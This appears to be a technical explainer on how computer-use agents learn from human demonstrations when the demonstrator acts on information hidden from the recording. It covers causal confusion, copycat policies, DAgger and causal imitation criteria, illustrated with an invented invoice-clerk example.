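# Inferring intent from computer-use demonstrations when the demonstrator knows more than the agent can see

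## What a recording of computer work contains and what it leaves out

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Developers train many of these agents on demonstrations, which are recordings of people carrying out tasks. These people often act on information that isn't in the recording. For example, an accountant holds back a payment because of a phone call, or an assistant gives a file an odd name because her manager likes it that way. An agent trained on such a recording isn't shown the reason for the action, so it could learn any of several quite different rules that produce much the same clicks. Those rules lead to different actions later, when the agent works alone and circumstances have changed.

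### How the agent works

Computer-use agents run in a loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* breaks into five steps. The developer sends the model a task, the model returns a list of actions, and the developer's program executes them in order. The program then captures the new screen and sends it back, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. *Computer use tool* describes the same loop for Anthropic's model Claude, which has 17 tools. Most are mouse and keyboard operations such as dragging, scrolling or holding down a key. Two return images, one a screenshot of the whole display and the other a zoomed view of one region for text too small to read otherwise.

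Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, writes the loop as a formula. At each step the agent draws some reasoning and an action from a probability distribution

π(reasoning, action | x, h, o)

where x is the user's instruction, h is a limited window of the agent's own recent responses, and o is the current screenshot. Apart from what the model learned in training, nothing else reaches it. If a fact bears on the task and appears in none of the three, the agent has to guess it or go and find it.

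The screen shows enough to complete many tasks. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) sees only screenshots, up to 20 at a time, and has no access to the code behind a web page. It scores 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks with explicit instructions. It fully completes 18.5% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where workflows are longer and a simulated user has some of the needed facts.

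### What a trace holds

A trace is the stored record of a demonstration. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documents one in unusual detail. Its recorder runs in the background on an annotator's own computer and saves screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for assistive software such as screen readers. The annotator then reviews the recording and submits it with a written statement of the overall goal. The resulting dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

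Those steps are an edited record of what happened. A typical task produces thousands of low-level signals, so Wang and colleagues apply rules that merge key presses into strings of text and small scrolls into one scroll, and that keep only the start and end points of each mouse movement. They then pair each remaining action with the last visually distinct frame from before the mouse began to move, because a frame from the instant of the click would show the cursor already on the button and reveal where to click.

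Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUA-Suite* that sparse screenshots lose the movements and visual feedback between actions. They instead kept about 55 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second, with the full path of the cursor, covering some 10,000 tasks in 87 applications. Even this video would not record what a person was thinking about during a long hesitation over the "approve" button, though it might well record the hesitation itself.

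Companies that automate office routines have kept similar records for years, usually as logs. In *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs*, Abb and Rehse (2022) compared 12 approaches from research and found six recurring attributes: the type of action, the element it acts on, the application, the element's place in the interface, any value the user typed, and the time. They also examined nine commercial tools, which do not record business context, so users have to add it themselves.

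None of these formats has a field for the demonstrator's reasons. The raw demonstrations behind *Qwen-CUA* consist of the task, screenshots, actions and resulting computer states, and the annotators did not explain each step. In the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) treats this as a normal feature of imitation learning, since one can collect pairs of situations and actions without access to how the expert decided.

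### Kinds of hidden context

Hidden context is information that influenced the demonstrator's actions and is missing from what the agent observes. It comes in at least five kinds.

Off-screen events are the plainest kind of hidden context. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of an airline whose experts set profit margins on tickets. The experts know about seasonal patterns and outside events that are not in the dataset. Actual prices also vary with operating costs, which the experts do not know when they choose the margin. Shao and colleagues model these two influences separately. Only the events count as hidden context here, because the costs affected the recorded price but not the experts' decisions.

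Memory is harder to classify, because the remembered fact may once have been on a screen. If a clerk reads an email on Monday and acts on it on Thursday, a recording that starts on Thursday won't show the clerk reading it. The same problem can arise within a single task. Of the 100 office tasks in the benchmark that accompanies *UI-Mate*, 67 require the agent to reuse information it met earlier, and an agent with a limited window of screenshots may no longer have the one it needs.

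Recordings also leave organisational rules unstated. *Work2Skill* (2026) gives the example of the request "submit my reimbursement", which leaves out where to file the claim, what receipts it needs and how to check it first. A recording of one successful submission shows what was done in that case, but not the rule behind it. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns recorded expert work into written instructions for agents. It concludes that screenshots and traces cannot fully supply domain conventions and validation habits, so the system includes a separate step where users type them in.

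Private preferences are like rules, but no colleague or manual could supply them. *UI-Mate* gives templates, file organisation and naming conventions as examples, and notes that writing them all into a prompt can take as much effort as doing the job. Users therefore leave them out, and the agent may make different choices on each run.

Finally, a recorder can miss material that was on the screen. According to *Work2Skill*, selected frames can skip a brief state, and a stored copy of the accessibility tree may not match the interface at the time of the click. A common example is a second monitor outside the recorded area. Recordings miss even more for blind users, who work from speech that no screenshot contains, and the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) logs screen-reader announcements for these users. Better recording can capture this kind of missing material, but not what the demonstrator learned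 in a phone call.

### From traces to a policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed so far. The simplest way to get one from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action from recorded data alone. For a finite set of actions the training procedure minimises the sum, over all recorded steps, of

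−ln π(a | s)

where a is the action the person took and s is the recorded situation. The penalty is small when the policy gave her action a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Santana states the assumption underneath: the data must allow the learner to infer the correct action for any given situation. Hidden context breaks that assumption. Adding recent history to the input sometimes repairs it, as when an earlier screen showed the missing fact.

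Behavioural cloning is off-policy, meaning that it learns only from situations the demonstrator reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this is a problem even when nothing is hidden from the learner. One mistake can take the learner to a screen the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples and is likely to err again. A policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is up to 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if one mistake did not make others more likely.

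Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations, then runs it. The expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action she would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the data, retrains the policy on everything, and repeats the process. This makes the learning on-policy, meaning it draws on situations the learner itself reaches. Under the conditions Ross and colleagues set out, the expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T². However, the expert's labels still reflect everything she knows, including what the learner cannot see.

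### A clerk and a thousand invoices

In an invented example, a clerk goes through 1,000 supplier invoices and approves or holds each one. She holds exactly the 100 whose suppliers are in dispute with her company, which she knows from phone calls. These include 80 of the 200 invoices above $10,000 and 20 of the other 800. The screen shows the amount but nothing about disputes, so from the screen alone, the chance of a hold is 40% for an invoice above $10,000 and 2.5% for any other.

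Perfect behavioural cloning would reproduce those two percentages. Shao and colleagues make the general point that an imitator without the expert's private information can at best learn her average action given the history it has observed. Another hundred thousand invoices from the same clerk would make estimates of the percentages more precise, but the imitator still could not tell which large invoices to hold.

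The agent still has to use these chances to choose an action. If it always takes the likelier action, it approves every invoice, because both chances of "hold" are below one half. It then agrees with the clerk 90% of the time but pays every disputed invoice. If it samples from the chances, it holds 100 invoices on average, as many as she does, but catches only 32.5 of the disputed ones (40% of 80, plus 2.5% of 20), and its agreement with her falls to 86.5%. For comparison, one other agent holds every invoice above $10,000, and another asks the clerk about each of those invoices, follows her answer, and approves the rest.

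| Agent | Agreement with the clerk's recorded action | Disputed invoices held (of 100) | Undisputed invoices held (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the likelier action | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Samples from the chances | 86.5% | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| Holds every large invoice | 86% | 80 | 120 |
| Asks about every large invoice | 78% | 80 | 0 |

The agent that asks questions has the lowest agreement with the recording, because a question never matches a recorded "approve" or "hold". But it gets the most final decisions right, 980 of 1,000.

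If the disputes are about overcharging, the amount predicts the clerk's decision because overcharging both raises the amount on the invoice and leads, through the phone calls, to her decision to hold. Overcharging is then a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences two recorded things and so makes them correlate. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a variable the expert observes and the imitator does not becomes an unobserved confounder for the imitator.

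An intervention breaks such a correlation. It sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls it an "appropriately exogenous causal process". *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing from doing and writes doing as do(x). In the recordings, every invoice the clerk holds is disputed. If a program presses "hold" on an invoice picked at random, the chance of a dispute stays at 10%, because no phone call prompted the program to press it. Intervening on the amount also breaks its correlation with disputes. If someone split a disputed $12,000 invoice into two of $6,000, the clerk would hold both, while an agent that goes by size would probably hold neither.

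With this in hand, one can separate four things that an agent might take away from the clerk's recordings.

The agent might learn the demonstrator's frequencies, the 40% and the 2.5%, without learning what causes them. These frequencies describe one batch of invoices and one set of disputes, and they become outdated when either changes.

Or the agent might learn to hold large invoices, using size as a visible stand-in for the clerk's reason. Researchers call this causal confusion, which means that a learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but does not cause them. Once the company settles its disputes, the clerk will approve every invoice, but this agent will keep holding the large ones.

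Trying to supply missing reasons can attribute invented beliefs to the demonstrator. For *Qwen-CUA*, a model wrote a rationale for each recorded step after the fact, and the developers filtered the rationales for consistency with the screen and the action. A rationale such as "this amount exceeds the approval limit, so I will hold it" would pass that kind of filter even if the company had no approval limit. Evidence of the real reason may also be discounted when it is available. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) instructs a model that writes first-person thoughts for recorded actions to "treat speech as a weak hint for why" and to prefer the visual evidence where the two conflict. The model could therefore give little weight to a clerk muttering "they rang about this one", even if that were the only true explanation in the recording.

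The clerk's employer would presumably want the agent to notice when the screen does not show enough to decide, and then check a list of disputes or ask. Her recordings contain no example of this, since the calls came to her and she never had to look anything up. Developers can teach this habit in other ways. In some *Qwen-CUA* training tasks, a simulated user holds facts that the task requires and reveals them only when the agent asks. The reward depends on the final state of the computer, so asking increases the reward only if it leads to the right result.

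Good prediction of held-out actions, meaning recorded actions kept back from training, does not distinguish these four. Three agents could all give "hold" a 40% chance on large invoices and 2.5% on small ones. One has learned only these frequencies, another treats size as the reason for holding, and the third writes a sentence about an approval limit before each hold. All three would get the same score on fresh recordings of the same clerk. The agent that asks would score worse.

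Tests like this are common because they take few resources and need no running software. Wang and colleagues built one from their own recordings and accept several correct actions at each step, which is fairer to an agent that reaches the same goal in a different way. Nayak and colleagues' collection includes a similar benchmark, in which a model sees a goal and a screen and must give the next action. Checking the final state of the computer is a stronger test, and it would favour the agent that asks, provided the person who wrote the check had the list of disputed suppliers.

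## Learning the wrong cause: the brake-light experiments

An agent that holds invoices because they are large makes the same kind of mistake as a driving network in a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning, and both see the road through the windscreen. Network A also sees the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. A mask hides the dashboard from network B. Both networks fit the recorded driving closely, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. With no human to press the pedal first, the light stays off and A never starts to brake.

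A did worse than B, even though it had all of B's information and more. Researchers already knew that cloned policies perform badly in situations the demonstrator never reached. De Haan and colleagues proposed that this often happens because the policy relies on a wrong cue, which they call causal misidentification.

### Why the light passes for a cause

A pedestrian steps into the road, and the driver brakes for as long as the pedestrian is there. From one moment to the next, two chains of causes run side by side:

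pedestrian earlier → braking earlier → light now

pedestrian earlier → pedestrian now → braking now

The brake light and the current braking both result from the earlier pedestrian, so they occur together although the light does not cause the braking. The state and action at the previous moment act as the confounder, even though the recording contains them.

Held-out recordings of the same driver show the same pattern, so a policy that relies on the light scores well on them. The pattern no longer holds once the policy drives, because its own mistakes now affect whether the light comes on. An intervention exposes the error sooner. If someone rewired the light and switched it on by hand, the policy would brake but the driver would not. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can match the expert's response to every such intervention only if it has the right causal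 graph, that is, if it correctly identifies which inputs affect the action.

Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs caused the expert's actions. In a simple control task called MountainCar, the two inputs that drove the expert's choices carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about her next action. A misleading third input carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the real causes. A standard test for causation checks whether an input is still informative once the previous state and action are known. On this test, all three inputs fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The test fails because the task is deterministic, so the previous state and action already determine the present state. Much office software is also deterministic in this way, since the same click on the same screen usually opens the same window.

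### Five games and a simulated road

De Haan and colleagues tested whether real learners make this mistake, using MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained on each task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each learner cloned an expert in one of two versions of the task. The confounded version added the expert's previous action to the input, either as an extra number or as a small symbol drawn on the game image. The original version used random noise in place of the number and left the game image unmarked. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

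All the learners reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. In the original version, their rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. In the confounded version, they needed many more demonstrations to reach the same rewards, or never reached them. In Pong, the confounded learner predicted held-out actions better than the learner trained on the original version but still played worse.

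De Haan and colleagues had added the cue themselves in these tests, so they also looked for the same pattern in experiments where nobody had added one. They found it in driving experiments by Dequan Wang and four co-authors, who had trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions as an input. The policy with this history predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove a shorter distance (144.92 against 268.95) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). Ordinary overfitting would not explain this, because an overfitted policy does worse on held-out recordings. De Haan and colleagues interpret the results as causal confusion, but the collision counts varied a great deal, and Wang's group had not set out to test why history made the driving worse.

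### Searching for the right inputs

Their remedy has two stages. The first trains one network to act on any selection of inputs. If there are n inputs and each may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. A graph can be written as a list G of ones and zeros, one for each input, and the network computes

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X is the list of inputs and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that inputs marked zero drop out. The network also receives G itself, because otherwise it could not distinguish a missing input from one whose value happens to be zero. Training draws a new random G each time and penalises wrong predictions as usual. The finished network contains a policy for every graph, including one that sees only the pedestrian and one that sees only the light.

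The second stage searches for the graph that works, which it can do through trial runs. The program picks a graph, runs the matching policy for one episode and records the total reward. It then uses linear regression to fit a weight to each input, giving higher weights to inputs that tend to appear in successful runs, and uses these weights to pick the next graph. The weights are needed because there are too many graphs to try them all. Pong and Enduro had 30 inputs each, which makes more than a billion candidates.

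The search can also use an expert's answers. The program runs the mixture of policies to collect situations, selects those where the candidates disagree most, and asks the expert what she would do. A pedestrian in the road with the brake light off is a useful case, because a policy that responds to the pedestrian will brake and one that responds to the light will not. The program then favours the graphs whose policies match her answers.

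On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes, and the search identified the true causes. Expert queries recovered part of the lost performance but still beat DAgger, which does not choose the most informative situations to ask about. To get similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues used 20 in one test, and tens of thousands on Hopper.

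The method assumes that each input describes one separate thing. When the experimenters replaced MountainCar's three inputs with numbers that each mixed all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries (closer to zero is better). Images don't come as separate factors, so for Atari another network first had to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to vary independently. Trial runs then helped in all three games, but expert queries did not work. The experimenters' explanation is that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring well. A desktop full of windows would be much harder to separate into factors than a frame of Pong.

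Both searches need something beyond the recordings, either an expert who answers questions or a reward. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither, but they must be able to choose how each demonstration starts. They set the starting state at random and record the expert from there. They then mask each input unless some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's next few actions. Because the start is random, no earlier event can have produced the relation. They prove that with unlimited recordings, and under their assumptions, the procedure almost never masks an input the expert uses. In two simulated control tasks, the resulting policy clearly beat plain cloning and came close to a policy for which the experimenters had masked the misleading cue by hand, though a gap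 remained in one task. This approach could suit software, since a developer can reset a virtual machine to any chosen state.

### Copying the previous action

A learner can learn the wrong cause even without a brake light if it can infer the expert's last action from recent frames. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a driver who brakes for many frames at a red light, then accelerates for many more. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts the driver's action correctly in every frame except the one where the light turns green, but when it drives by itself, it keeps braking and never leaves the light.

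They call this the copycat problem and expect it when consecutive actions are very similar and the learner can recover past actions from its input. The clerk's work could meet both conditions. Suppose her screen did show a flag on disputed invoices, and she worked through them supplier by supplier, so that the 100 disputed ones came in ten blocks of ten. An agent that repeated her previous decision would be wrong only at the start and end of each block, about 20 times in 1,000, so it would agree with her 98% of the time without looking at the flag. Working alone, it would approve the first invoice and then all the others.

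To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six simulated robot tasks, the cloned policy was easier to predict than the expert. On Hopper, the network's error for the clone was about an eighth of its error for the expert. More predictable clones tended to earn lower rewards, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

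Their remedy needs only recordings. In the policy network, an encoder summarises the recent frames, and another part chooses the action from that summary. A separate network, the adversary, predicts the previous action from the summary, and training rewards the encoder when that prediction is wrong. Removing all information about the previous action would do harm, because the previous and next actions have much in common. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so training does not push the encoder to remove what the two actions share. A penalty on the total information in the summary discourages other irrelevant detail.

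| Average reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one frame | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| De Haan and colleagues | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The earlier graph search did worse here than plain cloning from two frames, probably because it could not separate these richer inputs into factors. The two rows for plain cloning also show that extra information does not always hurt. The experts in these tasks could sense how fast each joint was moving, but the learners saw only joint positions. A second frame lets a learner estimate speed, and adding it improved the reward in five of the six tasks. The history that lets a learner recover speed can also offer it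 a shortcut.

On Hopper, training with the adversary but without the extra information penalty made the policy's predictions of held-out expert actions about ten times worse, measured by squared error, but more than doubled its reward. This matters for testing computer-use agents, because a developer who chose between the two policies by their accuracy on recordings would have picked the one that earned less reward. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement with image input, which most computer-use agents work from.

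### Asking the demonstrator for a second signal

The demonstrator knows what she is responding to, so she could simply indicate it. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. From the eye-tracking data they built a map for each frame, brightest where the player was looking and fainter where she had looked shortly before or would look shortly after. Training then minimises

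cloning error + λ × (difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map)

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The finished agent needs no eye tracker. The approach relies on the player's gaze not being drawn to the misleading cue, and its developers concede that an expert may sometimes get distracted.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 15 Atari games, adding the previous action to the picture as in the 2019 experiments. With this addition, gaze training raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain cloning, compared with 13.0% in the unaltered games. In the driving simulator the gain was a little over 8%. But in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained agent still scored lower with the misleading symbol than plain cloning did without it. They also say that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. A learner can still infer the last action from the movement of the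 ball, even when gaze shows that a symbol in the corner is irrelevant.

In Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), *CIVIL*, a person teaching a robot arm puts small markers on the objects that matter and says aloud what she is doing. A simplified version of their coffee example shows why she might need to. Suppose the robot should reach for a cup at position c, and in every demonstration a bowl stands directly behind it, at the same left-to-right position b. The rule

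target = w₁c + w₂b

then fits every demonstration perfectly as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) mean "go to the cup" and (0, 1) mean "go to the bowl". A thousand more demonstrations with the same arrangement would not help to choose between them. If someone then moves the bowl 10 centimetres to the right, the second rule misses the cup by 10 centimetres. Dai and colleagues prove the general point for linear policies with any number of inputs.

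Training makes part of the network's internal summary match the positions the markers gave during the demonstration. A program takes the spoken words, finds the named objects in the camera image, and blacks out everything else. After the policy has learned from these filtered images, a second network learns to produce the same summary from unfiltered ones. The robot then no longer needs markers or speech.

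In one simulated task, the robot learned to pick up a block from 120 demonstrations in which the block was always on the left or right of the table. It then almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, while each of five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. In another study, ten volunteers each had five minutes per method to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, enough for about 11 ordinary demonstrations or 9 with markers and speech. The robots succeeded about 40% of the time with ordinary demonstrations and more than 77% with markers and speech. The study was small, and eight of the volunteers had worked with robots before, but it suggests that a few minutes spent giving reasons can help more than extra examples.

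### When the right cause is missing

All these remedies require the right cue to be in the input. Network A relied on the brake light, but the pedestrian was also in its input, so it could still learn to use the right cue. Pfrommer and colleagues contrast this with a driver who reacts to honking that the learner's camera can't pick up, a problem their method does not address. The clerk's phone calls are like the honking, because no selection of inputs from the clerk's screen will include them.

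The two problems combine when something visible stands in for the missing cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reinterprets the driving example by treating the road hazard as a hidden confounder that causes both the braking and the light. If fog hides the hazard from the camera, the light is the best evidence left. The clerk's screen has no flag for disputes, so the invoice amount stands in for one. When the stand-in is the learner's own earlier action, the error is called latching.

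A search for the right inputs can still select a stand-in for the real cause. Suppose a program compares a policy that sees the amount with one that doesn't, and asks the clerk about more invoices from the same pile. Her answers still reflect the calls, and disputed invoices are still more often large. The −ln π penalty from behavioural cloning averages about 0.23 per invoice with the amount and 0.33 without it, so the search would keep the amount.

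Randomising the amounts would expose it, since she would then hold 10% of large and small invoices alike. But an agent that ignores the amount has no other cue to use, so it gives every invoice a 10% chance of being disputed and approves them all. The crude rule of holding every large invoice would at least stop most of the disputed ones. Removing the wrong cue therefore makes the agent less useful while the disputes last, though it keeps the agent from holding large invoices unnecessarily once they end.

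Using the demonstrator's gaze and speech as extra signals has a similar problem. The clerk may well be looking at the amount or the supplier's name while she thinks about a call, and training on her gaze would then strengthen the agent's reliance on that stand-in. Her speech could include the real reason, but *CIVIL* uses speech to find objects in an image, and a phone call doesn't appear there.

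### Evidence from agents that operate screens

No published experiment appears to test for causal confusion from demonstrations in office or web software. Such a test would train two agents on the same recordings, one with a misleading cue and one without, and compare them on live tasks. Work on video games may come closer. *Game2Player* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Yue and colleagues about an open game-playing model. That paper's title includes the claim that "scaling behavior cloning improves causal reasoning".

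The evidence for ordinary software is indirect. *Less is More* (2025) found that adding the four previous actions to an agent's input raised its success on individual steps from 62.5% to 66.0%, and that also removing unrelated screen elements raised it to 68.8%. Past actions may help because they show how far a task has progressed or because the agent copies them, and a score on recorded steps can't separate these two explanations. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) has the same limitation, since its policy receives the true previous action from the recording at every step and never has to continue from its own mistake.

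Computer work may be less prone to copying than driving is, because a click often leads to typing and then to a click somewhere else, but raw recordings still contain long stretches in which nothing happens. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, collected 2.4 million demonstrations of simple browser tasks and got the best results after removing steps where the person did nothing. This also removed runs of identical actions that a copying policy could exploit, which may explain the improvement, although they did not test this. Their network received its previous action as an input, and it did much worse with cloning alone than with cloning and reinforcement learning together. Copying and the information in the reward could both have contributed to that gap.

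Two studies describe agents misled by their own history. In *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of business software tasks, an agent tried to press an "Add" button but clicked nearby text instead. The click was added to its record of past actions, and the agent continued as though it had worked. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models often became most likely to repeat a command just after seeing it fail. Neither study traces the behaviour to human demonstrations. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning also picked up wrong cues, so imitation is not the only way this happens.

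*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) comes closest to switching the brake light on by hand, because it makes the visible screen contradict the underlying page structure. Two specialised agents that answer with screen coordinates followed the structure in 2% to 7% of trials, about a tenth of the rate for general-purpose models. But when the experimenters added an element to the structure that did not appear on the screen, another coordinate-based agent clicked on it in 84% of trials. These tests show which cue an agent follows, but not whether it learned to do so from demonstrations. The same design would work for an agent trained on the clerk's recordings. A tester could change only the amount on an invoice and see whether the agent's decision changed.

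## When an expert with hidden information can be imitated at all

An agent can sometimes imitate an expert well without knowing everything the expert knows. Suppose a clerk uses the left-hand printer because a colleague once recommended it. An agent that never heard the advice can use either printer and do the job equally well. But if the clerk holds a payment because of a phone call, an agent that missed the call will often make the wrong decision. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact criterion for distinguishing such cases when the expert makes a single decision.

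### The test for one decision

The test starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The variables include the expert's action, X, and the outcome, Y, which measures how well the decision turned out. The recordings leave out Y and may leave out other variables. The imitator can use recorded variables that its action does not affect.

An imitator matches the expert if its outcomes have the same distribution as hers:

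P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

Here do(π) means that the imitator's policy π chooses the action in the expert's place. The recordings must be enough to calculate π, and π must work in every possible world that fits both the diagram and the recordings.

The test looks for any link between the action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. Erasing the arrows that leave X removes that effect, so any link that remains comes from somewhere else, usually a shared cause. Imitation is possible if and only if the imitator's inputs include a set Z, which may be empty, such that

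X is independent of Y given Z, in the diagram without the arrows out of X.

The imitator then uses the policy π = P(x | z), which takes each action as often as the expert did for the same values of Z. Behavioural cloning therefore works, given enough data, whenever the imitator sees everything that influenced the expert's choice.

One of their driving examples fails the test. A drone films a highway from above and records each car's position and speed, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The driver should accelerate exactly when the traffic variable and the tail light have the same value, and she always does. The light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the traffic is doing, so the drone records her accelerating half of the time in either kind of traffic. An imitator that copies those frequencies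 perfectly is right only 50% of the time, and no other rule based on the traffic alone would do better. In the diagram, the light has arrows to both the action and the outcome, and the imitator has no input that accounts for this link.

The same example passes if we remove the arrow from the light to the outcome. The driver still reacts to the light, but success now depends only on her acceleration and the recorded traffic. A copy reproduces how often each acceleration occurs in each kind of traffic, so it succeeds as often as she does, even though it accelerates at different moments. The case of the clerk's invoices is like the failing version, because a dispute affects both her decision and whether paying would be a mistake.

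Adding an input can also break imitation that would otherwise work. In another highway example, the drone also records whether a car in the left lane brakes. The front car's light influences both the driver and the left-hand car, and the weather influences both the left-hand car's braking and the outcome. The driver's speed doesn't depend on the weather, but a policy that uses the left-hand car's braking as an input makes its speed depend on the weather indirectly. Each speed then no longer occurs in the same mix of good and bad weather as it did for the driver. In a test using real highway data, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the imitator's outcomes and the expert's, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.0018 without the extra input and 0.2937 with it.

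### What the recorded frequencies can add

When the diagram fails the test, imitation is impossible in at least one world consistent with the diagram. Imitation may still be possible in the real world, and the recorded frequencies can sometimes show that it is.

Suppose an assistant chooses between express and standard delivery after hearing on the phone how impatient the customer is. Her choice affects the delivery date, and the date affects whether the customer complains. Impatience affects both her choice and the complaints, so the diagram fails the test. But if the recordings include the choice, the date and any complaint, they still reveal what each choice would do. Impatience doesn't affect the date directly, so one can read the effect of the choice on the date straight from the data. To find the effect of the date on complaints, one compares orders with different dates but the same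 choice. The front-door formula combines the two steps:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

where x is the choice, w the date and y the complaint, and x′ runs over all the choices the assistant might have made.

Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example with this structure. The expert succeeds 82% of the time. By the formula, always taking action 1 would succeed 18% of the time, and always taking action 0 would succeed 82% of the time, so an imitator can match the expert by always taking action 0. An imitator that copied her action frequencies, 82% action 0 and 18% action 1, would succeed only about 70% of the time, because its actions would not depend on the hidden factor as hers do.

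If the recordings leave out the outcome, such as customer satisfaction, a recorded variable such as complaints can stand in for it, provided that the action influences the outcome only through that variable. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 random models of this kind and found that an imitator could match the expert in half of them. The proportion may be quite different for real jobs, because the models' probabilities were drawn at random.

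An imitator can also match the expert's success rate while succeeding in different cases. The assistant might send parcels by express to impatient customers, while the imitator uses the same delivery method for everyone and gets the same number of complaints from different people. The total number of complaints would hide this difference, but a manager who had promised fast delivery to particular customers would notice it.

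### Several actions in a row

Computer tasks usually take many actions, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to sequences. Its first example shows hidden information that is harmless. A driver reacts to car horns, which a learner with only cameras can't hear. The horns depend entirely on the cars in front, behind and to the side, so a learner with cameras facing all three ways can work out when a horn would sound and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, no policy does better than 50%, while the driver is always right. Similarly, a phone call the agent can't hear doesn't prevent imitation if it only repeats an email that the agent can open.

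For a sequence, the test works backwards from the last action. Each step treats all later actions as already under the imitator's control, with the arrows into them redrawn to show the inputs the imitator will use. The current action must then either pass the single-decision test in the redrawn diagram or no longer have any effect on the outcome. Kumor and colleagues prove that imitation is possible exactly when some choice of inputs lets every action meet one of these conditions, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such inputs.

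The second condition allows a later action to repair an earlier mistake. Suppose a clerk gives a request a provisional category based on a phone call. A document with the same information then arrives on her screen, and she sets the final category, which is the only one that counts. An agent imitating her can't hear the call, so it has to guess the provisional category. A wrong guess does no harm if the agent bases the final category on the document, but it makes the final category wrong if the agent carries the guess forward.

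A hidden factor can also cause trouble several steps later. In one constructed case, an expert knows the result of a hidden coin toss and enters it. The screen then shows whether a second hidden coin matches the first, which she also enters. Her two entries together always identify the second coin. An imitator can't see the first coin, so it has to guess the first entry. Knowing whether the coins match doesn't reveal either one, so its two entries identify the second coin correctly only half of the time. Under an older criterion for sequences of actions, from general causal inference, this case would have been wrongly judged imitable.

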